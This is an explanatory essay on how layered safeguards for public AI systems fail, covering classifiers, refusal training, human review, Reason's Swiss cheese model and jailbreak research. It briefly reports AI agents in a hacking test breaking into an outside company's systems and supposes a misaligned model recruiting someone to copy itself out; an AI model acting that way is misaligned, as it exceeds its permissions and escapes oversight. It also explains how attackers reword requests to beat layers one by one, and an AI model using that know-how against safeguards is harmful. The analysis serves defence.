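# How layered safeguards for deployed AI systems fail: engineering faults and unused procedures

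## The safeguards around a deployed AI system and the ways they can fail

Companies that offer AI systems to the public, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, forbid certain uses of them and enforce the ban with several safeguards. A safeguard is any measure for stopping people from using a deployed system to cause harm, or for limiting the harm if they do. Usage policies set out what customers may not do. Training makes the model decline harmful requests. Classifiers, which are separate programs, score requests and answers for signs of harm, and staff investigate the accounts that the classifiers flag. Engineers call each safeguard a layer and call the use of several layers defence in depth. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert survey of AI risks and remedies, gives the usual reason for this practice, which is that every technique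 has limitations and another safeguard may still work when one fails.

Harmful requests still get through. Sometimes engineers built a layer badly. Sometimes the company had a procedure that would have caught the request, but nobody carried it out. Sometimes nobody had recognised the danger, so no layer was designed to detect it. These failures can look identical from outside, but they need different repairs. For example, retraining a classifier won't help if nobody reads the queue of warnings.

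### Misuse and jailbreaks

Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose that the provider forbids. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the Google DeepMind researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. They distinguish misuse from misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and from mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing that it will. Misuse and misalignment differ in whether the person or the AI system has the bad intent, and Shah and colleagues separate them because measures against a hostile person differ considerably from measures against a misaligned model. They acknowledge that the categories overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself out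 of the developer's computers.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, makes the same division. OpenAI uses refusals, classifiers and later detection of abuse to guard against malicious users. To guard against unauthorised actions by the model, it uses alignment training and monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a task. OpenAI had a case of unauthorised action in July 2026, when AI agents running a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company outside the test. This was not misuse, because no customer had asked for the break-in.

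A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should have blocked. The user might present the request as fiction, or split it into pieces that each look harmless. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model and had to be stopped by other safeguards, and attackers may find methods that the tests do not include. Users can also get harmful help without a jailbreak if no safeguard recognises the request as harmful.

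### The path of a request

In a hypothetical case, a man opens a commercial chatbot to plan how to disable a regional ambulance dispatch centre by flooding it with fake emergency calls.

The usage policy is the first safeguard a user meets, though he probably does not read it. The policy takes in no information about him and stops nothing by itself. It works through the other layers by telling engineers and reviewers what to look for. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists threats, terrorism, weapons development, destruction of property or systems, and attempts to get around the safeguards among the uses that the company may prohibit. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's policy staff work with outside specialists in fields such as terrorism and child safety to test the policy against difficult prompts. The findings then inform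 training and detection, so these later safeguards are likely to miss a harm that the policy omits.

The next safeguard is account checks, in which software, sometimes run by an outside firm, acts on who the user appears to be. Anthropic blocks accounts that look fraudulent, and in 2026 it began asking some users for identity documents. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that the check covers only some functions. According to Anthropic's support pages, a separate company, Persona, collects and holds the document and a selfie. OpenAI at first opened Astra's most advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers. A man who wants help with planning and some scripts would probably get past this stage without showing a passport.

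When a user submits a request, an input classifier scores it. Anthropic builds its classifiers from its own Claude models and runs several at once, each detecting one kind of harm. Microsoft's documentation of abuse monitoring for the Azure OpenAI service describes classifiers that sort harmful text and images into categories and assign each a severity level. The service then filters content in real time against preset thresholds. To detect images of child sexual abuse, Anthropic compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded picture with databases of known material. When a request scores high, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's words, so that the model answers more cautiously. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer altogether. Setting the threshold is a compromise, because a stricter one also flags innocent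 users. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work on defending computers.

If the request passes, the model itself may refuse, based on the text of the conversation and whatever the provider has added to it. OpenAI trains its models to refuse to provide instructions, tactics and planning that could enable violence, but to discuss violence as history or news without operational detail. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra to apply a more conservative boundary for users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so two people can send the same words and get different answers.

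An output classifier then scores the answer, which the input classifier could not see. A bland question can produce a dangerous answer, so checking the prompt is not enough. Microsoft screens both prompts and answers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also added classifiers that use the model's activations (its internal computations), so they do not depend on wording alone.

After the man gets his answer, other software monitors his account over time. Microsoft's system scores how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score. For some risks, including hacking, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation. A model summarises each interaction, and a further analysis of the summaries identifies accounts whose conduct looks suspicious only when the interactions are viewed together. Anthropic's investigators also compare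 activity with normal patterns of use and watch hacker forums for signs of abuse that the automated systems have missed.

A flagged conversation goes to human review. At OpenAI, trained staff look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time, then decide whether to dismiss the flag, act on it or escalate it for closer study. At Microsoft, another AI model reviews the material first. Staff step in when the automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low, and they need a manager's approval to open the material. Some customers with confidential data can get an exemption from human review, though Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

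Which cases reach a reviewer depends heavily on the software that screens them first. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* specifies that experts review possible child sexual abuse only when a classifier flags it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* adds reports from users and outside bodies as another source of leads. But someone planning harm alone in a private chat has no other user to report them, and if the classifiers miss the conversation, quite possibly no employee will ever see it.

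Finally, people decide what to do about the user. OpenAI can disable his account, ban his other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones, and he can appeal. Microsoft's customers are usually organisations, so it normally emails them and gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending them. Most of OpenAI's enforcement stays between the company and the user, but it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Its staff judge this using structured criteria and advice from behavioural experts, and they do not require the user to have named a target, a means and a time.

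These last steps can limit harm but often cannot undo it, because the man may already have his plan by the time a reviewer reads the flag. The companies' published descriptions set out what is supposed to happen but give no figures for how many flagged conversations staff read, or how soon.

### Reason's Swiss cheese model

The best-known model of layered defences comes from accident research. In *Human error*, a short article for the *British Medical Journal*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared the defences of a hospital or a power station to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice stops some dangers but has holes that let others through, and these holes keep opening, closing and moving. One hole seldom does any harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and a hazard passes through them all. Reason's slices include engineered devices such as alarms, people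 such as pilots and surgeons, and written procedures, so the model covers both hard safeguards, which act through a technical mechanism, and soft ones, which work only if somebody carries them out.

Holes have two origins in this account. *Active failures* are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system: slips, lapses, mistakes and breaches of procedure. Their effects are immediate and usually brief. Reason's example is Chernobyl, where operators broke plant rules and switched off one safety system after another. *Latent conditions* come from decisions by designers, managers and procedure writers. Those decisions need not have been mistakes, and the conditions they create can lie dormant for years. Some, such as understaffing and time pressure, provoke errors. Others leave lasting holes, such as an alarm that no one trusts or a procedure that no one can follow.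 At an AI company, a reviewer who accidentally closes a serious case commits an active failure. A budget that pays for only half the reviewers needed to handle the flags is a latent condition.

Reason argues that managers should focus on latent conditions, such as an unworkable procedure, because these can be found before anyone gets hurt, while the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee. He opposed the habit of blaming the person closest to the accident and thought the question to ask afterwards was how and why the defences failed.

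The Swiss cheese model seems safer to use as a shared vocabulary than as a guide to how any particular system will behave. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces it to an evening in 1987 when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and Reason added the holes. The cheese image came later, from the air safety investigator Rob Lee, and the 2000 version was a simplification for doctors. Reason conceded that no experiment could refute the model, but said he had never meant it as a scientific theory of that kind. Even specialists interpret it differently. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) surveyed 85 people who considered themselves familiar with the model, most of them in health care quality work. While 89 per cent recognised that plugging a hole makes a system safer, only 32 per cent chose adding a slice,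 which is the central idea of defence in depth. The respondents were volunteers and the questionnaire was untested, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Larouzee and Le Coze report an objection from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that the model assumes independent barriers and a degree of chance in whether the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines the assumption of independence for AI, where one weakness may run through several layers. The assumption of chance is an even more basic problem for misuse. Perneger describes the model as drawing attention to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". A wrong dose of medicine may happen to reach a nurse who is too tired to check it, but a person who wants forbidden help from a chatbot can deliberately look for a weakness by rewording the request each time it fails.

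Suppose that three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, independently of one another. A single request then has a one in a thousand chance of getting past all three. Someone who sends a thousand different versions, each with that same chance, has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker can also tell which layer stopped a request, and can keep the trick that beat one layer while working on the next, they need on average ten attempts per layer, or about thirty in all. These numbers are invented, and real layers may be easier or harder to beat, but an attacker who can work on one layer at a time needs far fewer attempts than the one-in-a-thousand figure suggests.

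Software flaws also help an attacker because they tend to persist. Unlike a nurse's tiredness, which passes by the next shift, a classifier's blind spot remains until engineers find it and retrain the classifier. Meanwhile, the attacker can share the wording that gets past it. But searching for a blind spot leaves traces. Thirty failed attempts from one account are the kind of pattern that Microsoft's monitoring scores as intentional, so account monitoring matters more against an attacker than against accidents. The attacker can spread his attempts over several accounts, though the provider can try to link them.

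Reason's wider classification of unsafe acts includes sabotage, but as a breach of rules by someone inside the organisation. Shah and colleagues make the adversary central. Where there is none, they argue, ordinary safety engineering such as testing can reduce risk drastically. For misuse, they want testers to have advantages that an outsider would lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser thresholds, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers can.

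### Three causes of failure

The ambulance case can go wrong in three ways. In each, the man gets his plan, and callers with real emergencies cannot get through for one evening.

Suppose first that the provider had foreseen attacks on emergency services and trained a classifier to catch them. The man describes his project as a load test for a call centre. The classifier runs but scores the request as harmless, and the model also treats it as a load test and helps. This is an **engineering fault**, a failure in the design or construction of a safeguard that ran, or should have run, and could not stop the harm.

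Suppose the classifier works better. His first messages score too low for an automatic block but high enough for human review, so the software puts them in a queue. The company's instructions require staff to check that queue every day, but nobody does. Over the following week, the man gets the rest of what he needs from an account that a reviewer would have closed on the first morning. The cause is an **unused procedure**, a step that the company had established and made available, and that the situation called for, but that nobody carried out.

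In the last version, the classifiers meet their specification and the reviewers clear their queue every day. But the people who listed the harms thought of bombs, malware and fraud, and did not think of jammed emergency lines. No classifier is designed to detect the request, no training example resembles it, and nothing about it reaches the queue. This is a **hazard identification failure**, in which nobody recognised the route to harm, or somebody decided the safeguards should not cover it. A better-staffed review team would not have helped, nor would a more accurate classifier for the harms already on the list.

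To tell the causes apart, an investigator needs to know what the company had foreseen, what its safeguards did on the day, and what its staff were supposed to do next. The man's chat log contains very little of that. The categories also do not match Reason's exactly. A badly built classifier and a gap in the list of harms are both latent conditions that existed long before the man arrived. The unopened queue looks like an active failure by a reviewer, and it may be one. But if the software sent ten thousand false alarms a day to a team of two, an engineering problem contributed to the reviewer's neglect.

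## What makes a safeguard hard or soft

In the ambulance case, the classifier ran automatically, but the review queue only worked if somebody opened it. Reason (1997) drew this distinction between hard and soft defences in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. Assetivity's review of the book lists physical barriers, interlocks, alarms and protective equipment among the hard defences. An interlock prevents a machine from running in an unsafe state, such as a microwave oven with its door open. The soft defences include surveillance by regulators, licensing, training, supervision and permit-to-work systems, which require a crew to get permission before starting a dangerous job.

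By this division, classifiers and refusal training look hard, while usage policies and human review look soft. An alarm is harder to classify because it sounds by itself but prevents nothing unless someone responds. A classifier that only flags conversations has the same limit, because a person still has to read the flagged conversations.

Safety writers disagree about whether soft measures count as barriers. An early definition by Taylor, which Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2022) quote in *Barriers Involved in the Safety Management Systems*, covers "equipment, constructions, or rules that can stop the development of an accident". Others reserve the word for physical countermeasures, according to *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a review of accident theories by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. British security guidance in CPNI's *Create strong security culture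 hard measures* uses "hard" for procedures for dealing with staff who break security policy, which would be soft in Reason's sense.

### The test for an independent protection layer

Process engineers, who design refineries and chemical plants, have a test they can use to decide which safeguards to rely on, for both hard and soft safeguards. To count as an *independent protection layer*, a safeguard must be specific (it targets a particular hazardous event), independent (it still works when other layers fail), dependable (it does what its designers intended) and auditable (staff can confirm this through regular testing and maintenance). In *Applying the layers of protection analysis (LOPA) method to high containment level*, Harsono, Waters and colleagues (2025) apply this test to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

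*Safeguards and IPLs*, product documentation from the engineering company GE, describes a vessel in which a low liquid level could release high pressure into other equipment and rupture it. A controller normally closes a valve before this happens. A low-level alarm counts as a separate layer because it has its own connections and hardware, so it still works if the controller fails. Staff can inspect the alarm routinely, it is available at least 90 per cent of the time, and it measures the liquid level directly.

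The criteria matter because engineers multiply the layers' failure rates. In one calculation by Harsono and colleagues, a fault occurs once in ten years. One layer fails to stop it one time in five, and another fails one time in ten. Two further factors, 0.1 and 0.2, account for other conditions needed for harm to occur, such as the hazard being present at the time. Multiplying these gives 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00004 accidents a year, or one in 25,000 years. Including two other faults raises the combined rate to one in about 3,800 years. If the laboratory will accept no more than one accident in 100,000 years, it needs a further layer that fails no more than about one time in 26. The result is only as accurate as the estimated failure rates and, like the Swiss cheese model, it assumes independent layers and no adversary.

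Harsono and colleagues accept procedures as layers, for example when staff have training in how to respond to an unsafe situation. But McLeod (2016) reports in *Issues In Assuring Human Controls in Layers-of-Defences Strategies* that some companies refuse to count any control that relies on human performance. In slides from 2016, the British safety regulator HSE described the independence of operators and their tasks as hard to achieve and demonstrate. McLeod explains that the same person or team often carries out several controls, so fatigue or a heavy workload can defeat all of them. A second person's check may also help less than companies assume. He still thinks human controls can qualify if a company specifies the judgements, decisions and actions it expects from people, and the situation in which they will be needed.

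Engineered layers can fail the test too. AIChE's *Demonstrating Separation and Independence of Automated Systems* (2015), a conference abstract from the American chemical engineers' institute, sets a key requirement for plant automation that the equipment responding to a dangerous event be independent of the control equipment that might cause it. Refusal training does badly by this standard because the model that has to refuse a harmful request would also write the harmful answer. A prompt that misleads the model about a request's purpose can remove the refusal and produce the answer in one step. An output classifier is a better candidate because it is a separate program, although it may still share blind spots with the model.

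Dependability is also difficult to establish for refusal training. In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls it an open question whether such training can reliably overcome robustness problems. Human review could qualify as a layer if reviewers have a defined task and enough time for it, and if records show when each flag arrived, who opened it and what they decided. Without those records, nobody could audit the review. According to AIChE's *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, chemical engineers themselves often leave auditability until someone has to carry out the audit, which may never happen.

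The consultancy Primatech points out that a safeguard can be adequate for one hazard but not for another. For example, a database of fingerprints of known abuse images is a good layer against those images but wouldn't help against the ambulance plot.

### Automatic and consistent safeguards

The word *hard* suggests that a safeguard works by itself and also that it does not give way. A steel door does both. With AI safeguards it is better to ask about these properties separately:

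- Does the safeguard act without a human decision at that moment? If so, it is *automatic*, which is what makes it hard.
- Does it give the same result every time people seek the same forbidden help, however they present the request? If so, it is *consistent*.

| Safeguard | Automatic? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint comparison for known abuse images | Yes | Yes, for exact copies of listed images |
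| Refusal training | Yes | No |
| Classifier trained to detect harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Rule that reviewers must close any account with a confirmed fingerprint match | No | Yes, when somebody carries it out |
| Human review of an ambiguous conversation | No | No |

Even if a classifier gives identical text the same score every time, it counts as inconsistent here if a paraphrase gets through. This happens because its training examples cannot cover every wording. Software is most likely to be consistent where the harm always takes the same form. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that static tools, such as programs that search for fixed patterns of characters, give the same result each time for specific kinds of check but can miss problems that depend on context.

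Any two reviewers who follow the rule about confirmed matches will close the same accounts, because it leaves them nothing to decide. But a reviewer has to apply the rule, so it has no effect on a day when none is working. By contrast, two reviewers who read the ambulance man's conversation might disagree about whether his load test is genuine. Even so, human review isn't necessarily the weakest safeguard in the table. The Forum considers it "potentially less exploitable" than other monitoring in the near term, because people may judge ambiguous cases better, but it gives no measured comparison.

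How a safeguard can fail depends partly on whether it is automatic. Nobody can forget a step that software performs, so if the step goes wrong, an investigator should examine its design, settings and upkeep. A safeguard's consistency affects how much an attacker gains by rewording a request.

### Safeguards with hard and soft parts

Most AI safeguards involve several steps, some of which may be hard and others soft. SINTEF separates the task of a barrier from the hardware, software and people that perform it. For instance, an operator with a portable gas meter and a radio can do the job of a gas detector that is out of use for maintenance. According to the review, the line between physical and non-physical measures is not absolute. Even a fireproof wall loses much of its value if someone runs cables with flammable insulation through it.

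Refusal training is hard at the moment of use because no employee decides whether the model will answer. It is still a hard safeguard even though users can often get round it with a jailbreak. When a false story gets the model to answer, no staff member has neglected a duty, and engineers have to fix the fault.

A classifier with an adjustable threshold is also hard when a request arrives, but the earlier choice of threshold is soft. The Frontier Model Forum describes this adjustability as an advantage, because developers can match a classifier to their tolerance for risk. But a poor setting can make the mechanism useless, as in an industrial accident that McLeod describes. A crew was pumping nitrogen from a truck into a chamber at the end of a pipeline. The truck's automatic pressure cut-off was set at 6,000 pounds per square inch, but the chamber could safely hold only 350, so the cut-off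 gave it no useful protection even if it worked perfectly.

Suppose a manager raises a classifier's threshold to reduce complaints, and a harmful request then scores just below it. If the company required tests before any such change and the manager skipped them, an unused procedure contributed to the failure. If the company had no such requirement, the fault is in the safeguard's design. McLeod mentions the Center for Chemical Process Safety's longer list of criteria for protection layers, which includes access security and management of change. These two criteria apply to who may change the threshold and what they must do first.

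A written usage policy is a soft safeguard when an employee has to consult it and a hard one when software applies it to every message. Developers can have a language model apply the policy and block any request it classifies as harmful. Automation does not fill gaps in the policy, such as a failure to mention emergency telephone lines. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these classifiers are also prone to miss a malicious request when the user splits it into harmless-looking parts or spreads it across accounts. Running them on more text takes more time and money, and a smaller, cheaper model may be less accurate.

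A person usually decides to ban an account, and software then rejects every attempt to log in to it. But the company wants to keep out the user, who may be able to register again with another email address even when the login block works correctly. If the company never built a way to connect the new account with the old one, the design was inadequate. If staff were told to search for related accounts and didn't, they left a procedure unused.

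Identity checks for access to a stronger model combine hard and soft safeguards in another order. The Forum describes developers reviewing an applicant's intended use, identity and trustworthiness before granting access to a model with weaker restrictions. Software can check whether a passport is genuine, but a person has to decide which professions or research projects justify access. Software can then exclude everyone else, but it can also admit an approved user with bad intentions, or someone who has stolen an approved user's account. The Forum therefore suggests combining access controls with monitoring and requiring approved users to follow good security practice. It also says that detailed monitoring may be inappropriate when those users handle classified or sensitive information, so the people with the most powerful access may sometimes be the hardest to monitor.

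### The Frontier Model Forum's grouping

The Frontier Model Forum groups protective measures, which it calls mitigations, by what they act on. *Capability limitation* aims to keep dangerous knowledge or skills out of the model. *Behavioural alignment* shapes how the model responds, and includes refusal training. *Detection and intervention* involves monitoring requests and answers and acting on what is found. *Access control* governs who can use a model and what the model can reach. *Supporting ecosystem* measures help governments and other organisations defend themselves.

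Capability limitation takes place before any user arrives, so it is not a step in handling requests. One method is to filter material about weapons out of the training data. In accident research, this resembles reducing the hazard itself, which SINTEF distinguishes from putting a barrier between the hazard and its victim. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge does not have to be stopped from sharing it. But users can supply missing information in a prompt or through further training, and a model may work out the rest from harmless material. Much of the information also has good uses; research on pathogens, for example, contributes to vaccines. In mid-2025 the Forum reported that developers relied more on measures that act after deployment, because they could implement and assess these more reliably.

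The Forum also says that mitigations can be technical or administrative, a division close to Reason's hard and soft, but it does not base its five groups on it. Its detection group contains simple pattern-matching programs, classifiers and human reviewers. This grouping is useful to an engineer who wants to know which tools can inspect an answer, but less so to an investigator who wants to know why nobody acted on a warning, since a classifier and a reviewer can fail for quite different reasons.

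The Forum lists slowness, difficulty of scaling and loss of privacy as the limits of human review. A review queue that nobody opens is more of a management problem, and the Forum's report expressly leaves out organisational security, risk governance and safety culture. That is reasonable for a technical report, but a company that used the five groups as its only checklist could easily miss the causes of an unused procedure.

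### The argument for automating procedures

The story of the unread queue may suggest that the company should have given the job to software. The argument for doing so is short:

1. Hard safeguards act every time.
2. A safeguard that acts every time is more reliable than one that acts only when somebody carries it out.
3. Companies should therefore automate their procedures.

Industrial experience gives this argument some support. In a paper on major accidents, Reason observed that engineered safety measures had largely protected many high-risk technologies against single failures, but found that human failures were the dominant factor in the accidents he examined. Writing more procedures can make matters worse. SINTEF describes organisations with so many procedures that operators cannot find all those that apply to a job, and nobody has the resources to keep them consistent. When following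 the rules conflicts with getting the work done, staff may quietly stop following them, and managers may come to accept this.

Hard safeguards operate by themselves, but they act every time only while people keep them working. SINTEF mentions corroded sprinklers on the Piper Alpha oil platform, where a fire killed 165 people in 1988. During a blow-out on the Snorre A platform in 2004, the crew mistook an early sign of gas for an internal leak and blocked a local gas detector so that it would not shut down the main power. Assetivity's review cites research that linked 60 per cent of significant event reports from nuclear power plants to maintenance, testing and calibration. That figure comes second-hand from a 1997 book and does not show how often the equipment worked correctly.

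Maintaining an automated safeguard seems to require attention far less often than making individual decisions does. An engineer who checks a classifier in the morning may protect every conversation that day, whereas a reviewer has to make a fresh effort for each flag. Software can also record whether it ran, although somebody has to read the record. But one bad setting can affect every conversation until somebody corrects it, so hard safeguards act every time only if people maintain them and notice when they stop.

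A well-maintained safeguard can act every time and still give the wrong answer. A classifier may score the ambulance man's load test as harmless at every attempt, while an experienced reviewer might wonder why he wants to test a line he does not operate. McLeod argues that skilled people often prevent disasters by departing from standard procedures, and cites Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009. Reason likewise wrote that organisations with unusually few accidents treat human variability as "a force to harness", although they work hard to focus it.

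For example, the crew of Snorre A had to deal with a conflict between two protective measures. The emergency team had shut down the main power to avoid igniting the gas, but the crew needed that power to pump enough heavy drilling mud into the well to hold back the pressure. Nobody was hurt, and the crew eventually brought the well under control. An automatic system that could only shut down the power would not have done so.

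People remember the cases where someone prevented an accident, which can make human judgement look more reliable than it is. On the Snorre A well, Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority found that individuals and groups at the operating company and its drilling contractor had broken requirements in every phase of the work. A reviewer with hundreds of flags to clear is also poorly placed to exercise a pilot's judgement. Whether a safeguard should act automatically or rely on human judgement depends on the task. Acting every time makes a safeguard more reliable when people can state the correct result in advance, as with an exact copy of a known image, but it may only produce the same mistake more often when someone has to work out what a user intends.

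Even if software performs a particular step better, a company should not necessarily automate the whole procedure. SINTEF recounts Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves operators without regular practice, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. An added defence can also make some accidents worse. SINTEF repeats Reason's example of the French knights at Agincourt, whose armour was so heavy that they could not get up once they had fallen in the mud. Replacing people with software also makes the layers more alike, but *Maintenance and inspection as risk factors in helicopter accidents* recommends that successive barriers differ in kind and include operational and organisational ones as well as technical ones.

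These objections to removing people do not rule out automating the parts of a procedure that fail through inattention. In the ambulance case, software could record when the flag arrived, send it to a manager if no one opened it within a day, and suspend the account until someone made a decision. The reviewer would still judge what the man was planning. To stay in practice, reviewers could read a sample of ordinary conversations as well as the flagged ones. This arrangement would not help if the classifier never raised a flag, and innocent users might lose their accounts for days while they waited for a person to read their case.

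## Engineering faults in refusal training and classifiers

The software that decides what reviewers see can fail even when every employee follows every procedure. The fault may lie in how developers trained the model to refuse, or in how they trained a classifier, configured it or connected it to the product.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model gets most of its knowledge and skill from learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Its developers then train it on sample requests, rewarding useful answers to ordinary requests and, for forbidden ones, refusals or replies that leave out the dangerous part. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its training examples for biology included real conversations and artificial ones based on threat scenarios. One network has to learn both to help and to refuse, because this training does not add a separate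 part that checks requests.

*Jailbroken* (Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, 2023) is still the usual starting point for explaining why refusal training leaves gaps. It argues that helping the user and refusing harmful requests are competing goals, so an attacker can look for a prompt that makes the model favour helping. It also argues that refusal generalises less widely than ability, because a model acquires its skills from text of every kind but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. The model may therefore understand a request in a form that it has never learned to refuse. Developers have long since replaced the models studied in the paper, such as GPT-4, and later results support the account only in part.

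OpenAI's biology tests show the tradeoff between responding safely to dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. They measure how often each model does each of these without any classifiers. "Dual-use" requests have both legitimate and harmful applications.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe requests handled safely | 90.0% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
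| Dual-use requests handled safely | 92.1% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 84.8% | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused almost a third of the harmless requests. Over the next two models, OpenAI cut that share to about 1 per cent, and safety fell on both kinds of dangerous request. The drops are small and the table has no margins of error, so some of the change may be noise.

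Better training can reduce both unsafe responses to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones, although a developer adjusting one particular model often has to choose between them. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2 on all three measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refuses fewer harmless ones.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra's refusals generalise. It used AI models to write jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and hacking, and took half the prompts in each test from an attacking model whose output it had kept out of Astra's training. Astra still refused at high rates. In a second test, the attackers adapted over several turns of conversation, and Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from those it used in training. A model that faces ten attempts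 in this test passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them.

These results suggest that Astra learned something broader than a list of known tricks. The comparison with older models is less informative because OpenAI designed the fixed set of prompts to defeat those models and expected them to score badly. The same may apply to the hacking tests in which OpenAI found that Astra refused far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

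A model's capability only weakly predicts its resistance to jailbreaks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that scores on capability tests accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, needed about ten minutes to jailbreak some models and seven hours for others released six months later. Davies attributes such gains to engineering effort. That effort appears to be uneven, since jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours while those for other harmful content took ten minutes. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar figure, a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models, and adds that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. These times apply to whole systems, which may include classifiers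 as well as refusal training.

### Training a classifier and choosing its threshold

Developers can train a classifier for a single task because it doesn't also have to be helpful to users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers began with a *constitution*, a plain-language list of what to allow and block. It lists explaining high-school chemistry as allowed, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals as blocked.

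A language model without refusal training then wrote thousands of requests and answers for each category. Software translated and paraphrased them and added known jailbreak methods, so the classifier would learn to recognise the same content in many forms. The team also included ordinary harmless text to teach the classifier what to allow. Finally, they trained smaller language models on the labelled examples. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can add it to the constitution and generate fresh examples.

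The output classifier scores the answer after each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes it. Each score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If a score passes a threshold, the software stops the answer.

Lowering a classifier's threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more innocent ones. Suppose a chemistry student's innocent question scores 0.6 and a disguised request for help with a weapon scores 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 lets both through, and a threshold of 0.4 blocks both. No threshold blocks only the weapon request, because the classifier gave the student's question a higher score. To miss fewer harmful requests and also block fewer innocent ones, engineers need a classifier that ranks requests better.

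OpenAI chose a strict setting for GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against hacking, which block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Legitimate users whose prompts get blocked can retry them on a less capable model.

Developers often report a classifier's *recall*, the share of harmful examples it flags. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 had a recall of 94.8 per cent for biology and 80.6 per cent for hacking. But readers can learn little from recall without the matching rate of false alarms, because a classifier that flagged every message would have a recall of 100 per cent and make the product useless.

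### What Anthropic's classifiers achieved

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their system, and the best-known figures come from different versions. They tuned the first, a prototype, to be hard to beat, which made it refuse many requests needlessly. Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak for it, a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Some extracted part of the information, but nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

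The second version used smaller classifiers and a constitution for chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it with automated attacks rather than human attackers. It blocked over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, while the model without classifiers blocked 14 per cent. Adding the classifiers raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. The prototype's record against human attackers does not show that this version, which needs less computing and refuses fewer requests, would have resisted them for as long.

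*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported weaknesses in the 2025 design. Its output classifier scored the answer without the question, so it could miss answers that look innocent on their own. The team replaced the separate classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which scores the answer in the context of the whole conversation. This worked better but used 50% more compute.

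To reduce compute, they arranged classifiers in a cascade. The first classifier uses little compute and scores every exchange, passing suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more. The first can tolerate many false alarms because it only passes exchanges on and does not refuse them.

In the final system, which the team built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stage is a *linear probe*. As the model writes, the probe computes a score from a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. Because the model has already computed these activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's Gemma 3 models. A probe on the larger model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second classifier. The system then combines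 both scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

Training a probe to score unfinished answers is awkward, because each training example has one label for the entire exchange. Suppose that two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the probe's raw score over 16 tokens and giving each position *t* in the text a weight in training:

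weight(*t*) = exp(score at *t*) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all positions

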